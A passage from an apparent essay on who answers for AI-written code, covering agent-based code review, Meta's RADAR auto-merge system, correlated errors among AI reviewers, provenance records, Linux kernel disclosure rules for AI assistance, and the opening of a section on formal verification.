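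Tests also provide some of the evidence that a code review would leave. A test record shows which cases ran and what happened, while an approval shows far less about what the reviewer did. Tests written in plain language can help someone explain what the software should do, but the reasons for its rules have to come from elsewhere. Tests spread knowledge through the team only if people read them, and an agent's tests can be long. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests*, Claude's averaged 4,110 lines, which would take about 20 hours to read at 200 lines an hour. A team that stopped reading code because there was too much of it will probably not read the tests either.

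Whoever decides that a set of tests is enough for release should answer for that decision. At the access company, the agent chose the tests, and the company's rules allowed release without anyone looking at them. The person to question is therefore whoever made those rules, probably the director who ended human review. A company using StrongDM's method should be able to name the person who approved the scenarios and the score required for release. The healthcare operator chose which failures to test for and approved each release herself, so she could answer for both.

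The person who approves the tests doesn't need to read them all. Someone who knows the business can write the rules in ordinary language, such as "an extension never reopens a revoked account". For each rule, an agent can remove the code that enforces it and confirm that at least one test fails. If the agent can't find any code to remove, the software may not enforce the rule. At the access company, this would have exposed the fault before the release if the rule had been on the list. The best person to write that list may be whoever at the company helps customers close the accounts of people they have dismissed, even if that person has never written code.

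## Review by other AI agents, with human review kept for risky changes

Writing rules for every part of a product takes time, and tests miss problems nobody thought of, so many companies still want each change reviewed. To reduce the human effort, they have a second agent review the first agent's work, sort changes by risk, and send only the risky ones to people.

Using agents as reviewers and limiting human review to risky changes are separate choices. A company could have agents review every change and still require a person to approve each one, or it could have people review risky changes and let harmless ones through with no review. When a company combines agent review with limited human review, the reviewing agent also helps decide whether a person sees a change, so a fault that the agent overlooks may never reach a human reviewer.

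### How Meta's RADAR works

Meta uses both automated and human review on a very large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can review and merge a change with no person involved. Over the previous year, the number of changes per developer at Meta had risen by 51 per cent, and the amount of code in each change had roughly doubled. Agents accounted for more than 80 per cent of that growth, and the share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

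A change goes through RADAR in these steps:

1. RADAR sorts changes by source. It separates those that people wrote from those that programs wrote, and divides the programs into three groups. Some make the same mechanical edit everywhere by fixed rules, some use a language model to write each edit, and the third group is RACER, an agent that works from standard prompts called runbooks. People vet a fixed-rule program once, and RADAR then accepts its changes without an AI review of each one.
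2. It checks whether the source is eligible. Over the past 60 days, a runbook must have caused no production incidents and had few changes reverted or rejected. It also has a daily limit, which can be as high as 2,000 changes. A human author needs a suitable job and a team that is on call to deal with failures.
3. It excludes some code altogether, including open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and code that needs additional reviews. Meta also blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas.
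4. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. A threshold of P20 admits only the 20 per cent of changes with the lowest scores. Trusted runbooks get P50, other AI sources P20, and human authors P5.
5. An AI reviewer reads the change. It looks for safe edits, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and for signs of risk, such as a logic error or a way around the login. It accepts the change only if every edit is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk sends the change to a person.
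6. The usual automated checks must also give acceptable results. A program's change then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it, before RADAR merges it.

If a human-written change passes, its author can merge it at once and have a person review it later. RADAR waives that later review if the change also meets a stricter standard.

Each organisation within Meta can choose its own risk-score thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for programs so much that the score hardly filters anything, which leaves the decision mostly to the AI reviewer.

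### What the low incident rate means

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, peaking at about 25,000 reviews a day. Developers reverted RADAR's changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and RADAR's changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway, so the gap doesn't mean that it reviews code better than people do. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes cause incidents. The 1,000 flagged changes would include 60 of them, a rate of 6 per cent, and the other 9,000 would include 40, a rate of 0.44 per cent. The unflagged changes would cause incidents at about a fourteenth of the rate of the flagged ones, even if both groups had the same review. RADAR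 also excludes sensitive code and runbooks with bad records, so selection could explain much of the gap.

The denominator may also make RADAR look better than it is. Adams and colleagues calculate these rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. Some of those may never have reached production, and so had no chance to cause an incident there.

Meta also relaxed one threshold from P25 to P50, and the paper reports that this did not reduce safety. But it gives only one incident rate for the whole set of changes, without separate rates for before and after the threshold was relaxed, so nobody outside Meta can check that claim.

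Adams and colleagues acknowledge many of the limits. Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and the rules and the mix of changes kept shifting during the rollout. When several changes merge close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused an incident. Developers may also fix a fault without recording an incident, or revert a harmless change as a precaution. Other companies may lack the automated tests and gradual releases that Meta relies on to limit the damage.

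A fairer test would take changes that RADAR was ready to merge, send a random half to human reviewers, and compare the outcomes of the two halves. The paper reports no such test, but it does mention that experts examined every incident from RADAR's changes, and it seems to say that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, human review would have added little safety to these particular changes.

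The clearest benefit is time saved. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35 per cent lower than for human-reviewed changes. The paper also claims a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a change to closing it, which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100 per cent. The paper doesn't give the actual times.

### How many defects AI reviewers find

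RADAR's record doesn't show how many faults its AI reviewer misses. Benchmarks can give some idea, because they use old changes with bugs that people have since confirmed. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 such changes from 98 open-source projects and 800 from one large company. They asked agents to review each change without telling them that it contained a bug, and counted a review as successful if the bug was among the agent's top five findings.

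The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9 per cent of the bugs in the open-source changes. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had caught 47.7 per cent. The Claude Opus 5 agent caught a smaller share, 64.2 per cent, of the bugs that the original human reviewers had missed.

Agents' performance fell by up to 25.5 per cent on the company's own code, partly because a reviewer could see only 22.8 per cent of the bugs there from the diff, compared with 46.1 per cent in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of the wider system, as does finding the fault in the contractor example.

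The agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6 per cent of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2 per cent, so most failures came after they had opened the right file. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both described what the condition was supposed to do. A coding agent that confidently describes its own faulty change could mislead a reviewing agent in the same way.

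Other benchmarks give lower scores. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 584 changes with known defects, and even the strongest caught only about a third. Google's Gemini Code Assist caught 8.1 per cent. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), agents found about 40 per cent of the issues that human reviewers had raised. These benchmarks used different bugs, models and scoring rules, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But none of them supports treating an agent's approval as proof that a change is sound, and they all leave out bugs that nobody has found.

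It is also hard to say whether people do better. Yang, He and colleagues report that people catch 50 per cent of the bugs in their benchmark and that people and the best agent together catch 82.1 per cent. But the 50 per cent results from how the benchmark was built, because half its bugs are ones that human reviewers caught and half are ones they missed. The combined figure adds the 64.2 per cent of the missed bugs that the agent caught. A more informative finding is that people and agents tended to catch different things. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and agents at spotting severe bugs. Yang, He and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports dropping human review only for narrow changes that can do little harm.

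### Why a second agent is not an independent check

A second agent might catch a fault that the first one missed, but it helps less if the two tend to miss the same faults.

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults, and that a batch of changes contains 1,000. The first misses 100. If the second reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the first's, it catches 90 of those and only 10 get through. If both always miss the same faults, the second catches none of them and all 100 get through. For cases in between,

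P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that each reviewer misses a fault and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models used as judges. With that value,

0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09 = 0.045

so 45 faults get through, more than four times as many as independence would predict. The nine models weren't reviewing code, so this only illustrates the size of the effect. On their own task, all nine were wrong about 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when independent judges would all have been wrong about fewer than one. Together they were worth about two independent judges.

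People have the same problem. Engineers once hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions at once and using the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss it with each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted.

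Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random cases. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently. On two cases, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as forgetting that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately still make the same mistakes there.

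Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original experiment tested one small program, and they did not conclude from it that using several versions never helps.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the same specification to obtain 48 working programs from five coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the agent or the language did not eliminate these shared failures. Many programs made the same geometry mistake, using the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

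Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. It mostly got rid of the unusual failures, since the worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419. It couldn't correct a mistake that most of the group shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs gave 43 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when one model had written all three. Using different models therefore helps somewhat, but using more accurate ones may not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more closely correlated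 errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

Reviewing code is a different task from writing programs or answering questions. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) noted in March that none of the papers it surveyed had directly measured the faults that a writing agent and a reviewing agent both miss, though later experiments come closer to measuring them.

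In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that one model had produced. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. But that pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the best outside model, so the gain may have come as much from using a more capable reviewer as from using a different model. Song could not verify some of the session records, so this is fairly weak evidence.

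The reviewer's ability matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and another reviewed them without running any code and could rewrite them. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4 per cent on its own. Reviewing its own work left that figure unchanged, and review by GPT-5.5, the weaker model on these problems, lowered it to 82.8 per cent. Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's score from 71.6 to 89.7 per cent. A company that adds a different model as a reviewer for the sake of diversity could make its code worse if that model can edit the code.

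The most direct evidence is from Yang, He and colleagues, who also tried combining several reviews of the same change. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol caught 65.6 per cent of the bugs that people had found before merging. If each review's misses were independent of the others', three such reviews would together catch 96 per cent (1 − 0.344³). Three reviews by Sol actually caught 68.0 per cent, and three by different models caught 66.8 per cent. Some of the shortfall may have arisen because another agent dropped correct findings when it merged the three reviews, but much of it is probably because bugs that are hard for one reviewer to find tend to be hard for the others.

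*The End of Code Review*, which argues that agents should replace human reviewers, accepts that models from the same family may share blind spots when they write and review code. It recommends requiring several agents with different models to agree before a change goes ahead. That would help with some faults but might not have helped the access company. Any number of agents could approve a function that reactivates revoked accounts if none of them knew the rule against it. A good agent might have asked what should happen to revoked accounts, but someone who knew the rule would still have had to answer.

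The same paper concedes that a person who is unsure about a change will usually say so, while a model may silently approve it. Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, argues that an experienced engineer's confusion about a change is a finding, because it suggests that the code is too complex or its purpose unclear. Allspaw doubts that a model can give this signal, since it can process almost any code. Developers could train models to report uncertainty, as *The End of Code Review* suggests, but a model's difficulty with some code does not necessarily mean that people will struggle with it.

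### Osmani on owning the decision to ship

Osmani used to advise programmers to review every line of generated code. In September 2026 he withdrew that advice, but he still held that every change needs some review and a person who "owns the decision" to ship it. How closely that person reads the change can depend on the stakes. Osmani (2026) had already pointed out in *Agentic Code Review* that someone working alone on a program nobody uses yet needs a different approach to review from a team maintaining a decade-old product.

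He describes how this works at Anthropic, where an AI reviewer comments on nearly every pull request but can't approve any. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) explains that the reviewer is a team of agents, which the company built because many changes were only being skimmed. Since its introduction, the share of pull requests that receive substantial comments has risen from 16 to 54 per cent, and engineers mark fewer than 1 per cent of its findings as incorrect. This low rate of false alarms doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. Anthropic analysed past incidents on its claude.ai site and found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them.

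Osmani thinks a third is a lot for a reviewer that never gets tired. He also suspects that careful people missed those bugs because code that fails in production often looks fine in the diff. This is a problem for his proposal, because the person who owns the decision has to judge how risky a change is before deciding how closely to read it. The access company's function was eight lines long and passed every test, so a busy engineer might well have judged it safe.

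The Claude Code team holds a similar view. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the team calls "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it. Asking those questions is a reasonable way to look for defects, but it doesn't determine who is accountable for the ones that get through. The team's post covers accountability in a separate section, "You land it, you own it".

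In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Osmani accepts that nobody reads that much more code carefully. An engineer who owns each decision to merge may therefore know little about many of the changes. RADAR lets changes written by programs merge without a person deciding on each one. This avoids the pretence that an engineer understood them all, but the changes then fail Osmani's test, unless whoever set the threshold counts as having decided for all of them.

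### Who answers for a threshold

Suppose a threshold someone set months ago lets through a change that no person approved and that does serious harm. Adams and colleagues explain how organisations at Meta configure their thresholds, but not who is accountable when one is too loose. The manager who chose it could blame the team that built the risk score, that team could blame the engineers who vetted the runbook, and those engineers could blame the AI reviewer. This is the problem of many hands again, and a company can avoid it by naming one accountable person in advance. The best choice is whoever has the power to tighten the threshold or turn the system off.

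That person can fairly say they couldn't have known about the particular change, but not that they couldn't have foreseen the overall result. Suppose a system merges 15,000 changes a day and one in 50,000 causes an incident. That is about two incidents a week, which whoever set the threshold has accepted to save reviewers' time. They can defend that decision without having read any of the changes, by explaining how bad the incidents were likely to be, how quickly the company could undo them, and what the reviewers did with the time they saved. Romanchuk and Bondar's suggestion of making someone answerable for a whole batch of changes would work in much the same way.

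The person responsible has to keep checking the threshold after setting it, because a good justification can go out of date. P50 admits the safer half of all changes, so if agents start producing riskier changes overall, half of them still qualify. Replacing the AI reviewer's model may also mean that it misses bugs the old one caught. Yang, He and colleagues found that this happened with some newer models in as many as 8.9 per cent of cases, even though those models caught more bugs overall.

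One way to do so is to have people read a random sample of the changes that went through automatically. If one change in 1,000 has a serious fault, they would need to read about 3,000 changes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one with such a fault. That is a fifth of a day's output in the example above, and the readers would still have to recognise the fault. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare and disastrous faults, though it is practical for finding common ones.

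For those, a company can do better by excluding whole areas of its code from automatic approval, as Meta does with code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The access company could have required someone who knew its account rules to approve every change to who can log in, regardless of the change's size or risk score. If it had relied on a score instead, its customer could have asked why it let a score decide this, and the director who ended human review would have had to answer.

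## Provenance records and what they prove

The customer may not ask that question until months after the theft, when the engineer has forgotten the request and the agent's session is long over. The company will then depend on its provenance record, which is a record of who or what produced a piece of software, by which steps and with which approvals. Such a record might show any of four things:

- who or what wrote the change
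- which steps ran, such as tests and builds
- who approved the change
- whether anyone understood it

Existing tools can record the first three fairly well. They don't record understanding, but a company can store evidence of it, such as a reviewer's written explanation.

### Names attached to a change

Most teams keep their code in Git, a version control system that stores each saved set of edits as a commit. A commit includes its author's name, but Git lets people enter any name, so this doesn't prove who wrote the code. A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence because it shows that someone with a particular key signed the commit. Git also makes it hard to change old commits unnoticed. Each commit's identifier is a hash, a value calculated from the commit's contents and the previous commit's identifier. Changing an old commit therefore changes every later identifier, which anyone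 with an earlier copy can detect.

Authors can add trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of a commit message, such as "Co-authored-by" followed by a name. Farrag and Saber found that vendors of coding agents use these fields differently. GitHub lists its Copilot agent as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code adds a trailer naming the model as co-author, which users can turn off. It posts its replies to reviewers under the user's own account, with a label in the text. Cursor signs its cloud agents' commits, which proves that they came from Cursor's product but not whether a person or an agent was the author. The Git and GitHub documentation that Farrag and Saber collected defines no standard trailer for agents.

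These fields would give an investigator at the access company a quick place to start. A standard Git command shows which commit last changed each line, so the investigator could trace the line that sets an account to "active" to the agent's commit in seconds. If somebody had reformatted the file since, the command might show that person's commit instead, and the investigator would have to look further back.

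### Audit logs and signed build statements

Hosting sites also keep an audit log of who did what and when. GitHub's log can mark whether an AI agent performed an action, but its entry for a submitted review has no field for whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented on it. GitHub keeps these entries for 180 days. After that, the pull request's own page normally still shows who approved the change, so Farrag and Saber go too far when they conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could establish from the published record who had endorsed it. Neither the log nor the page shows what the approver checked.

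Other tools cover the steps between the source code and the program that customers install. With in-toto, a project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. The person or server that performs a step signs a statement containing the hashes of the step's input and output files. A customer can then check that the right parties performed each step and that nobody swapped a file between steps.

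SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a customer can trust a build's provenance record. The lowest level requires only that the record exist, while the highest requires a protected build service to produce it, so that the project's own developers can't easily forge it. Sigstore makes signing easier. The signer logs in with an existing account and gets a certificate that lasts a few minutes, and the signature goes into a public log that nobody can edit without being detected.

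In-toto, SLSA and Sigstore can show that a step ran and that a named identity ran it, but Farrag and Saber point out that none establishes that a person reviewed the change. A company could make review one of the steps in its in-toto plan, but the signature would show only that the reviewer had signed. These tools are designed to catch tampering, so at the access company they would have confirmed that customers received exactly the function the agent wrote, including its fault.

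### Records of the agent's session

A session log contains the request, the files the agent opened, the commands it ran, the test results and the text the model output as it worked. GitHub links each of its agent's commits to such a log. In early 2026, Cursor introduced Agent Trace, an open format for attributing ranges of lines to a person, an AI model or a mixture of the two, and for linking those lines to the conversation that produced them. The attribution becomes less clear once people edit an agent's lines.

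The session log is the best evidence of the information an agent had when it wrote the code. It is weaker evidence of why the agent wrote a particular line, because a model's explanation of its own output may not match the computation that produced it.

Farrag and Saber also describe a proposal by Rhodes and Kang for a "proof of execution". It combines the limits set for an agent, a tamper-evident record of what the agent did, and enough information to replay the session. Software can then check whether the agent stayed within its limits. Rhodes and Kang accept that this doesn't show whether the limits were well chosen. The access company's agent would have passed this check, because nobody had told it to leave revoked accounts alone.

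In *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, Alenezi (2026) reviewed 23 studies and concluded that standards for tracking prompt versions and for development logs that an auditor could use remain underdeveloped.

### The duty to check and the missing record of it

Treude found that vendors' terms make users responsible for checking an agent's output. Farrag and Saber wanted to know whether the products leave any record that a user has done so. In August 2026 they archived 121 documents, 107 of them distinct. The documents consisted of documentation for four coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), pages on the controls that hosting sites apply to agents' work, and 18 policy documents from seven providers.

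They divided the work into nine events: assigning a task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running the checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. They then examined five dimensions of accountability:

- **Authority:** who may make this event happen?
- **Execution:** who performed it, and under whose name?
- **Verification:** who has to check the work, and can it go ahead without the check?
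- **Consequence:** do the terms place responsibility for the output on the provider or the user?
- **Record:** what trace does the event leave, and how long does the trace last?

At first they sorted checks on one scale, from enforced to merely advised to absent. One of Cursor's products didn't fit, because it enforces a check that no person performs. So they separated whether a check is compulsory from whether a person carries it out:

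| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Work can't proceed without the check | Required approval of a pull request | Cursor's approval of low-risk changes; required automated tests |
| Work can proceed without the check | Advice to review changes before merging | Comments from AI reviewers such as Cursor's Bugbot |

Even a compulsory human check may involve little checking. For example, a person can press GitHub's button for running automated workflows without having read the agent's change. Of the 15 compulsory checks that Farrag and Saber list in detail, vendors describe 13 as ones customers can turn on, turn off or get permission to bypass.

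Cursor's terms make the user responsible for "evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with" the use of its suggestions. Its approval product rates each pull request's risk and can approve those below a maximum set by the customer. The product withholds approval if an AI reviewer has reported a problem that needs a person, and Cursor says it doesn't replace a full code review. Farrag and Saber object that the approval takes the same form whether a person or Cursor's software made the judgement, so nobody can tell from it whether the customer evaluated anything. They don't claim that the terms and the product contradict each other, because a customer can delegate an evaluation and still be responsible for it. GitHub announced a similar option for Copilot's reviewer 16 days after Farrag and Saber collected their documents.

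GitHub's documentation describes an agent that writes commits and opens pull requests but can't approve or merge its own. Its terms describe a feature that returns "output". Individual users must review, test and validate that output before using it, but the three documents that GitHub serves directly to volume-licence customers don't impose this duty. A court might still find one in the general law. Brevity alone doesn't explain the omission. GitHub's 951-word supplement on generative AI contains none of the 21 terms that Farrag and Saber searched for, such as words for verifying or validating output. A 647-word supplement from Sourcegraph, another toolmaker, contains five of them and makes customers solely responsible for reviewing output before use.

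The policy documents never refer to any of the nine events as steps in software work. Five aren't mentioned at all, and words for the other four appear 70 times but only in other senses, such as the "assignment" of a contract. Farrag and Saber found no record, for any of the four tools or nine events, that would show whether a user had carried out the check the terms require.

The reliability of this result depends partly on how consistently people can apply the categories. A second person repeated 25 of the classifications without seeing the original labels and agreed on 23. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81 for whether a check is compulsory and 0.75 for who performs it. These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 13 and 12 decisions, and the 95 per cent interval for the second runs from 0.28 to 1. Both disagreements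 concerned the rule that Copilot can't approve or merge its own work. The second person couldn't find the rule in the archive because the page had failed to download, and the researchers then corrected the mistake.

Claims that something is missing are harder to establish. Farrag and Saber originally made eight claims that a vendor's documentation didn't cover some point, and later readers refuted five of them. The main finding is also a claim that something is missing. Further reading of the documents didn't refute it, but Farrag and Saber suggest judging it with that record in mind.

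The researchers state other limits too. Documentation doesn't show what teams do, and it changes often. They chose the four tools for their prominence and left out OpenAI's Codex. Much of the argument depends on a single page of Cursor's documentation. Both researchers used Claude in preparing the paper, and its maker, Anthropic, is one of the vendors they studied. They found no dispute or investigation that had failed because a record was missing, so the study identifies a gap without showing that the gap has harmed anyone.

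Some evidence from practice fits the finding. Farrag and Saber cite a study by Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 pull requests by agents. Of the merged requests, 15.4 per cent showed explicit reviewer involvement and 5.5 per cent showed no visible interaction. Of the rejected ones, 33.1 per cent had no visible reason for the rejection. Somebody may still have read these changes carefully without writing anything down.

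### Sign-off in the Linux kernel

Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so they have long needed rules about who vouches for a change. Since 2004, people who submit or pass on a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have added a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. By adding it, they certify a short statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin, which says they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The certificate doesn't cover whether the code works or whether the signer understands it.

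The Linux kernel's current guidance, *AI Coding Assistants*, forbids AI agents from adding this line because only a human can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the change must review all AI-generated code, check its licensing, sign off and take full responsibility. The line's wording covers only legal rights, but the guidance also requires whoever signs it to review the code. Maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into the kernel, can hold the signer to that duty, but they can't tell from the line whether the signer did the review.

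Under the guidance, AI assistants that fix bugs should also disclose what they could not do, such as build or test the fix. This record is useful because a maintainer who knows a fix is untested can decide what to do about it.

The Linux kernel's developers had more trouble recording which changes involved AI. At a meeting in late 2025, they agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable and that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). In the first version of the kernel's documentation on AI assistants, released with Linux 7.0, they asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the tool and the model's version.

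In July 2026, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the attribution trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) that the model's name was free advertising and told maintainers little. Others wanted to know what the model had done. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) had an agent add notes such as "design, codegen, tests" to the trailer. Another developer, whom Brauner quotes, listed some possible notes, ending with one for a contributor who had used the model for everything and had "no clue" what the code did. Only that note would have recorded whether the contributor understood the code, and it is hard to imagine anyone adding it honestly.

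By early November, the kernel's published guidance no longer asked for the shorter trailer. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of 18,533 commits to one version of the kernel carried it, although developers believed that AI use was much more widespread. Many contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it. One developer had called the rule impossible to enforce in a reply on the kernel's mailing list, since contributors could deny using a model and nobody could prove otherwise. Jonathan Corbet noted in a message about Brauner's patch that at least one maintainer was removing the trailers before accepting changes.

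The kernel project still wants contributors to disclose their tools. A separate document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, explains that reviewers' time is scarce and that it helps them to know which parts of a change came from a tool. According to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), the developers agreed that this information belongs in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes. There it helps a reviewer decide how closely to look, but someone investigating a fault years later would have to find the email as well as the commit. LPAR complains that nobody will readily be able to tell whether a model wrote the code behind a serious defect. But the trailer was missing from most commits, so its absence never meant that a person had written the code.

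Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, told the other developers that what matters is whether people understand their code, not which tools they use. Neither the sign-off nor the old trailer measures this understanding. Maintainers can check it by questioning the contributor on the mailing list, as long as the contributor answers without an agent's help.

Other projects have chosen different rules. In June 2025, the QEMU project, which develops software that imitates one kind of computer on another, adopted a policy of declining contributions it believed to contain AI-generated code. The project reasoned that contributors couldn't confidently certify the Developer Certificate of Origin while the legal status of such code was unsettled. Such a ban spares maintainers from judging whether a contributor understands an agent's code, but it depends on contributors' honesty as much as the kernel's trailer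 did. Kees Cook, a kernel developer quoted by LWN, argued that a ban would be "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable".

Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, accepts AI-assisted changes, but its policy asks contributors to explain their code and tell the reviewer which AI tool they used and how (Robertson, 2026, *Who reviews the patch AI helped write?*). Of the three projects, Ghostty comes closest to requiring evidence that contributors understand their code. An agent could write the explanation too, so the reviewer may need to ask a follow-up question that the explanation doesn't cover.

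### The record of the revived account

Suppose the access company had kept every kind of record described above. For the contractor feature, it would have these entries:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Commit | Agent as author, engineer as co-author, signed |
| Session log | The engineer's request, the files the agent opened, its commands and output |
| Test results | Four new tests and all the older ones passed |
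| Approval | None, because the company's rules required none |
| Audit log | Time of the merge and the account that performed it |
| Build statement | Signed by the build server, with the hash of the released program |

An investigator who started from these records after the theft could answer some questions but not others:

| Question | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Which edit let the contractor back in? | The agent's commit, which sets every extended account to "active" |
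| Who asked for the feature? | The engineer |
| Had anyone told the agent that revoked accounts must stay closed? | No, the rule appears nowhere in the session log |
| Did a test use a revoked account? | No |
| Did customers receive the code in that commit? | Yes, according to the build statement |
| Did anyone read the diff? | Unknown, since a person can read a diff without leaving a trace |
| Did the engineer realise that the function could reopen revoked accounts? | Unknown |
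| Who decided that such changes needed no human review? | Unknown, unless the company kept a history of its rules |
| Why did the company think the change was fit to release? | The tests had passed; any other reason is unknown unless someone wrote it down |

The company could use the records to write most of its report to the authorities. The records would also help it find other customers with reopened accounts, because the audit log shows the earliest date the fault could have affected them.

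The customer would be more interested in the unanswered questions, because it wants to know whether the company was careless. The investigator can ask the engineer and the director, but both may have forgotten, and both have an incentive to remember themselves as careful. A court might order the company to disclose its records, but those wouldn't include reasons nobody wrote down.

A signed list of the rules that the tests cover would fill some of this gap, especially if the signer also explained why they thought the tests were enough. An explanation written before the release is better evidence than a later recollection, because the signer doesn't yet know what will go wrong. It wouldn't prove that the signer understood the code, but it would give the customer something specific to question.

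### Surveillance and box-ticking

Detailed records can be used to monitor employees. A session log preserves an engineer's false starts and naive questions, and a manager could use it to rank people or look for grounds to dismiss someone. Engineers who expect this may stop asking an agent to explain code they don't understand, which would leave them knowing less about it.

A company that wanted proof that reviewers read the code might also track how long each one kept a diff open. Google's review tool already recorded enough data for Sadowski and colleagues to estimate how many hours a week developers spent reviewing. Such data is poor proof that a particular person read a particular change, because a diff can be open without anyone reading it. Reviewers who know about the tracking can also leave the diff open while they do something else.

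The case for recording what agents do is therefore much stronger than the case for recording how people read. An agent's commands and test results reveal little about any employee and explain a good deal about the software. The engineer's side of the conversation is more sensitive, so a company could allow access to it only after an incident. The company would also have to decide how long to keep these logs. Deleting them after six months protects employees, but a customer may not sue until later.

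The other objection is that people will fill in records without thinking. Farrag and Saber discuss the concern that reading leaves no natural trace and that a compulsory one would show compliance instead of judgement. Some kernel developers objected to the AI trailer on similar grounds. One called it noise on the mailing list and didn't want more bureaucracy to chase people about. Contributors also have a reason to leave the trailer out if it invites closer scrutiny.

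An overloaded reviewer can tick a box marked "I have read this change" as easily as she can approve the change without reading it. The box would only add another step to ritual review and make her easier to blame after a failure.

The objection is weaker for entries that other people can check, such as a rule listed with the name of the test that covers it. A colleague or an agent could run the test and might catch a careless entry before the release. Writing such entries takes longer than ticking a box, so a company would probably have to reserve them for its riskiest changes.

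## Formal verification and the specification someone must still read

A test of the rule on revoked accounts would cover one account or perhaps a handful. Formal verification proves mathematically that the program obeys the rule for every account, and a computer checks the proof. Its supporters think it could make unread code safe to release, because people would only have to read the rules.

### One proof for every account

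A formal specification states in logic what a program must do. The access company's unwritten rule would look like this:

∀ m, a, d: revoked(a) → ¬active(extend(m, a, d))

For every manager m, account a and date d, if the account is revoked, then extending it does not make it active. The symbol ∀ means "for every", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

A proof is a series of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. A proof checker is a program that rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow. Lean, a widely used proof checker, is also a programming language, so people can keep a program and the proofs about it together.

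The agent's function breaks the rule, so nobody can prove that the function follows it. If the contractor's own manager submits a request for a revoked account with a date next month, neither of the function's checks rejects it, and the function sets the status to "active". Some verification tools report a counterexample like this when a proof fails.

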